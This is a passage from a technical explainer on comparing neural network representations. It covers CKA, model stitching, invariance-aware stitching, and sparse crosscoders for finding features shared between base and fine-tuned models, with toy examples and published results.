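The effect of word order did change with depth. In the first layer, scrambling the words given to one model reduced agreement very little, and less than paraphrasing them did. In deeper layers, paraphrases scored closer to the intact sentences and scrambled versions scored further below them. This suggests that agreement in early layers mainly reflects which words are present, while agreement in later layers also reflects features that depend on word order. Changing a negation also had its smallest effect in the first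 layer, and the effect grew through the middle layers and shrank again towards the output. Measuring only the penultimate layer would have shown that agreement is sensitive to both changes, but not where that sensitivity develops.

These checks still compare layers at equal relative depth, which may pair the wrong layers when models differ greatly in size. They also omit the comparison of close and distant sentences. It therefore remains unknown whether the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 exists throughout the models or only near the output.

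## Comparing networks by function and by shared features

A similarity score doesn't show whether one network could use another's activations. In toy networks A and B, linear CKA is 0.82 between A's first layer (a, b) and its hidden layer (a, b, c), but only 0.70 between A's hidden layer and B's (a, 2c). Yet B's last layer could use A's hidden layer without loss, because a linear map turns (a, b, c) into (a, 2c). A's first layer can't replace either hidden layer this way, because c isn't a weighted sum of a and b. Even with a constant added, the best linear map from A's first layer gives the right label for only three of the four inputs.

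Model stitching tests whether one network's activations work inside another. Researchers use crosscoders to look for individual features that two networks share, which a similarity score does not identify.

### Joining two networks

Stitching feeds the output of network A's early layers (the sender) into network B's late layers (the receiver) through a small trained map s:

stitched(x) = B_{>j}( s( A_{≤i}(x) ) )

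Here A_{≤i} is the first i layers of A, and B_{>j} is every layer of B after layer j. Both parts stay frozen, so training changes only s. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of B. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a general tool for comparing networks.

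The map has to be simple, or it could solve the task by itself. In convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies one linear map to the channels at every position of the image. It has only 4,096 weights between two layers with 64 channels. In transformers, they applied one linear map to every token. As a control, they stitched in a sender with random weights. The penalty was high, especially in later layers, so the map alone couldn't solve the task. Fine-tuning all of the receiver's layers would be a worse test than stitching, because it can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

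Unlike CKA, stitching ignores activations that don't matter for the task. Adding 1,000 units that output random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but a stitching map can give those units a weight of zero. The result of stitching also depends on the direction, since network A's layers may work in network B even when B's layers don't work in A.

### Networks that can exchange layers

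Bansal and colleagues compared stitching with CKA on image networks:

| Difference between the networks | Stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Error rises by at most 3% | Varies, sometimes 0 |
| Training with or without labels | Error rises by at most 5% | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| More data, width or training time | Error falls | Can be 0 for data, about 0.7 for width |

The first row covers several ResNets, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. Some of the low CKA scores may come from the few dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues later found in large networks. In the second row, one network learned from labelled photographs, while the other learned its features without labels and had only a simple classifier added afterwards.

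For the third row, the group trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images. Early layers from the 25,000-image network improved the 10,000-image network, although its late layers had never received such activations in training. The middle layers depended most on the amount of data. In a follow-up experiment, the group trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's.

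Labels mattered less in early layers. The first half of a network trained only to separate animals from objects worked about as well in a standard ten-class network as that network's own first half.

### Two ways to train the map

Bansal and colleagues trained the map to make the stitched network accurate, which later papers call task loss matching. Direct matching instead makes the map's output resemble the activations that B's own layer j produces for the same input:

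minimize ‖s(A_{≤i}(x)) − B_{≤j}(x)‖ over many inputs x

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares both approaches. For linear maps, direct matching is a least-squares problem that needs no gradient descent. Klabunde and colleagues note that training a map by gradient descent takes more computation than calculating a score, and that randomness in the training can make the result unstable.

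The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose we take A's last layer, which contains only c, and stitch it back in after A's first layer. The later layers of A compare the signs of their two inputs and output 1 if the signs match. A map trained for accuracy can therefore send these layers the pair (c, 1). The signs match exactly when c is 1, so the stitched network is right every time. But direct matching finds no relationship, because c is uncorrelated with a and b.

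*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) establishes a theoretical link between stitching and similarity scores by showing that kernel alignment, on which CKA is based, can bound the error after stitching. A moderate score doesn't imply a high stitching error, however. In the toy networks, two hidden layers with a CKA of 0.70 can replace each other perfectly.

### Stitching a network to itself

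Stitching is a sequential test when both parts come from one network. Connecting layer i to the layers after a later layer j skips layers i+1 through j, and the accuracy shows how well a linear map can replace them. Deleting layers from a residual network, as in earlier sections, is the special case in which the map leaves the activations unchanged. A trained map can correct a simple mismatch in scale or direction, so a loss of accuracy after stitching is better evidence than a loss after deletion that the skipped layers do something a linear map can't.

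Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, did this for every pair of blocks in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, training the maps for accuracy. The table shows part of their results, with accuracy as a fraction of the original network's.

| Output taken from | Fed in after block 1 | After block 4 | After block 6 | After block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
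| **Block 1** | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| **Block 4** | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| **Block 6** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| **Block 8** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cells above the diagonal show the effect of skipping blocks. Replacing blocks 7 and 8 with a linear map causes a loss of only 3%, but replacing blocks 2 to 8 causes a loss of 60%. Most of the nonlinear processing needed for classification is therefore complete by the end of block 6.

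Below the diagonal, the network runs some of its blocks a second time, and accuracy is almost perfect everywhere. If we read these numbers as similarity, block 8 is as similar to block 1 as block 1 is to itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had found the same triangular pattern between different networks. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets and got high accuracy whenever the sender's layer was at the same or a greater relative depth than the receiver's. They suggested that either the late layers retain much more detail about the image than people assume, or the map produces unusual activations that happen to lead to the right label. Their measurements did not determine which explanation is correct.

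Balogh and Jelasity found evidence that stitching can produce unusual activations. For each block, they trained a detector to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unfamiliar kinds of image. When they stitched block 8 to the layers after block 1, the detector separated the stitched activations from normal ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00, where guessing scores 0.5). When they inserted a map after block 1 without skipping or repeating any blocks, the AUROC was only 0.55. Such a detector can't identify every misleading stitch, because a map can produce normal activations for the wrong inputs, as it does with the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in the toy example.

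They also checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, or to the layer at the same depth in a copy with another seed:

| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained for accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
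| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNet and 8.3% for the vision transformer. Maps trained for accuracy are therefore a poor way to find corresponding layers, and no method does well on the transformer.

### When a stitch fails

A high penalty is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a good map. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, to SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. Both models have 24 layers. They used a small two-layer network as the map instead of a linear one, and the task was to classify images from the fMoW dataset.

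| How training of the map began | Stitched at layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| By matching SigLIP2's activations at that layer | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| By matching SigLIP2's final activations | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

The group then trained the map for accuracy in every row. At layer 2, changing only the starting point doubled the result, so an analyst who used only the first method would have greatly underestimated how compatible the early layers are. Matching activations at the stitch works poorly there because the 22 frozen layers that follow can amplify small mismatches.

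The stitched models often did better than a linear probe on either original, but the added map might simply have learned the new task. To test this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same map into each model on its own. The combinations of two models still did better, so the map's extra capacity can't explain the whole gain.

Such self-stitched controls also show how much the procedure itself reduces accuracy. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) stitches two transformers that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from accelerator collisions. The stitch passes one summary vector to layers that normally receive a whole sequence of tokens. Networks stitched to themselves kept between 29% and 99% of their original performance, depending on the depth. A loss from stitching the two networks together is therefore meaningful only when compared with the self-stitched control at the same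 depth.

### A good stitch between networks with different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) object in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks represent the same information. They trained one network to classify handwritten digits by shape, on backgrounds of random colors, and another to classify only the background color. They then stitched the color network into the digit network using images in which each digit class had its own background color. At every layer tested, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

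The color network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore trained another sender on plain colored images without digits and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map on the plain images, so there was no shape information to pass on. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

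The group repeated the test with larger networks. In place of one sender network, they chose a random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and fed these to the receiver through the map. The table shows accuracy when stitching before different blocks of a ResNet-50.

| Sender | Receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
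| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | Birdsong | 15% | 25% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet without useful texture | 58% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| ImageNet without useful texture | ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds mainly because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can then move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label, whatever the clusters represent. When they added more noise and the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8, and so on for the other digits. This worked best in the later layers.

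The experiments with noise and birdsong test the receiver on a task it was never trained for, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. But the first color experiment follows their procedure, and it alone shows that a low penalty can't establish shared information. The objection is strongest for late layers, where classes are well separated. In the ImageNet network, clustered noise failed before the first two blocks, although Smith and colleagues note that longer training might have helped. Early layers also separate classes poorly, so clustering by class is a less convincing explanation for the low penalties that Bansal and colleagues found there.

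### Inputs that the sender cannot distinguish

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism and propose a stricter test. Standard stitching doesn't check which differences between images the sender ignores. Their method does so in three steps:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are almost the same as for x. Call the resulting image x′.
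2. Give x′ to the complete receiver network and record its response.
3. Train the map so that the stitched network reproduces this response, then test it on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender uses only color. The image x′ must match x in color but can differ in shape, so a receiver that uses shape will respond to the two images quite differently. The map learns from the responses to x′, so the stitched network does badly on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same differences, the receiver responds to x and x′ alike, and the stitch works.

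The group stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 network: the network itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network first trained without labels, and one that relied on colored pixels planted in the images. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers. With the new method, agreement fell with each sender in that order, down to chance for the fourth. The method works only if the map is trained on the receiver's own responses. If it is trained on the true labels of x instead, it can still use any cue that predicts them.

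Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that robust networks, whose training includes images altered to cause mistakes, were functionally similar to ordinary networks. But under the same stricter test, robust and ordinary networks differed, while two robust networks resembled each other more than any other pair did.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check these results against, and they tested only image classifiers. The images made from noise may also look unlike anything the networks would normally receive, so a low score could reflect differences that rarely affect behaviour on real photographs.

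### One dictionary for several layers or models

Stitching shows whether representations are interchangeable for a task, but it doesn't identify the features that two networks share. To find features, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction ideally corresponds to something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. But as Leask and colleagues point out, dictionaries learned separately from two models have no inherent relation, so an analyst has to match their features afterwards.

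A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from several sources at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). The sources can be layers of one model or corresponding layers of several models. If h_s is the activation vector from source s, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_s E_s h_s + e)

ĥ_s = D_s f + b_s

The encoder matrices E_s combine all the sources into one list of feature activations, f. A separate decoder D_s then reconstructs each source from that list. The vectors e and b_s are trained constants. Training minimizes

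Σ_s ‖h_s − ĥ_s‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_s ‖d_{i,s}‖

where d_{i,s} is the direction that feature i has in source s. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity loss, which keeps most features inactive on any given input, and λ sets its strength. It includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening the directions to compensate.

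#### Following a feature through depth

With one decoder per layer, the lengths of a feature's decoder directions show where in the network it is present. Network R, the small residual network from an earlier section, has the streams (3a, b, 0), (3a, 2b, 0) and (3a, 2b, c/2). A crosscoder could reconstruct all three exactly with one feature for each column, active when that column is 1 and inactive when it is −1. The decoder lengths would be:

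| Feature | Stream 0 | Stream 1 | Stream 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **b** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the table, feature a persists unchanged, block 1 strengthens feature b, and block 2 adds feature c. Linear CKA between streams 1 and 2 rounds to 1.00, so it does not reflect the addition of c. Separate sparse autoencoders would learn feature a again for each layer. A crosscoder can also follow a feature whose direction changes with depth, because each layer has its own decoder.

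The encoder reads every layer at once, so the table cannot show whether a feature is readable from one layer alone. Information in a late layer may activate a feature that also has a nonzero decoder in an early layer, even if the early layer's activations merely correlate with it. Training a probe on the early layer alone would test whether the feature is readable there.

#### Sorting features by model

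With one decoder per model, the lengths show which model uses a feature. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, one can compute

r = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature at similar strength. A value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the base model has it. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find features in a fine-tuned language model that the base model appeared to lack. The comparison produces a list of features rather than a similarity score, and an analyst can examine each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

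### Shared features that look new

The sparsity loss can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Suppose a feature has activation 1 when present, and its true direction has length t in one of the models. If the crosscoder gives it a decoder of length k in the same direction, that model contributes

(t − k)² + λk

to the loss. This is smallest at k = t − λ/2, or at k = 0 if t is less than λ/2. Every decoder therefore becomes too short, and weak ones vanish. With λ = 0.8, a feature of length 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.6 and 0. The ratio r is then 1, as if fine-tuning had created the feature, although its true value is 0.77.

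The loss also does not favor one shared feature over two separate ones. If a feature has a decoder of length 0.6 in each model, its penalty is 1.2λ. Splitting it into a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature, each with a decoder of length 0.6, gives the same total penalty and reconstructs the activations equally well. The analyst would then wrongly count two differences between the models.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many features that seemed specific to the chat model were also present in the base model. They checked this with Latent Scaling, which uses least squares to measure how strongly a feature's direction in the chat model appears in each model's activations. In the example above, it would recover the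 strength of 0.3 in the base model that the decoder had lost.

They also proposed replacing the sparsity loss with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. Decoders no longer shrink, because their length is not penalised. Training also favours a shared feature over two separate copies, because it takes up one of the limited places instead of two. In their comparison, BatchTopK greatly reduced both problems and revealed more features that were genuinely specific to the chat model.

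### Which layers to compare after fine-tuning

Crosscoders that compare a base model with its fine-tuned version usually read the residual stream at one layer near the middle. Features there tend to be more abstract than those near the input and less tied to the next token than those near the output. Using a single layer also reduces the computation needed. Leask and colleagues note that training a sparse autoencoder takes activations from hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens. The largest sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, while the model itself has 2 billion.

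An analysis of a middle layer can miss changes that appear in later layers. Wolfram and Schein found such changes in Gemma-2-9B with instruction prompts but not with web text. An analyst should therefore include chat prompts among the inputs and first compute a similarity score at every layer to see where the models diverge.

That score may still miss a change in how the units are organized. Bertram and colleagues warned in 2026 that a fine-tuned model can match another model on CKA or RSA while using different internal pathways. Their evidence comes from the digit networks described earlier, not from fine-tuned language models. To detect the difference CKA missed in those networks, they treated each unit as a point, located by its responses to the inputs, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. This similarity was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the specialized ones.
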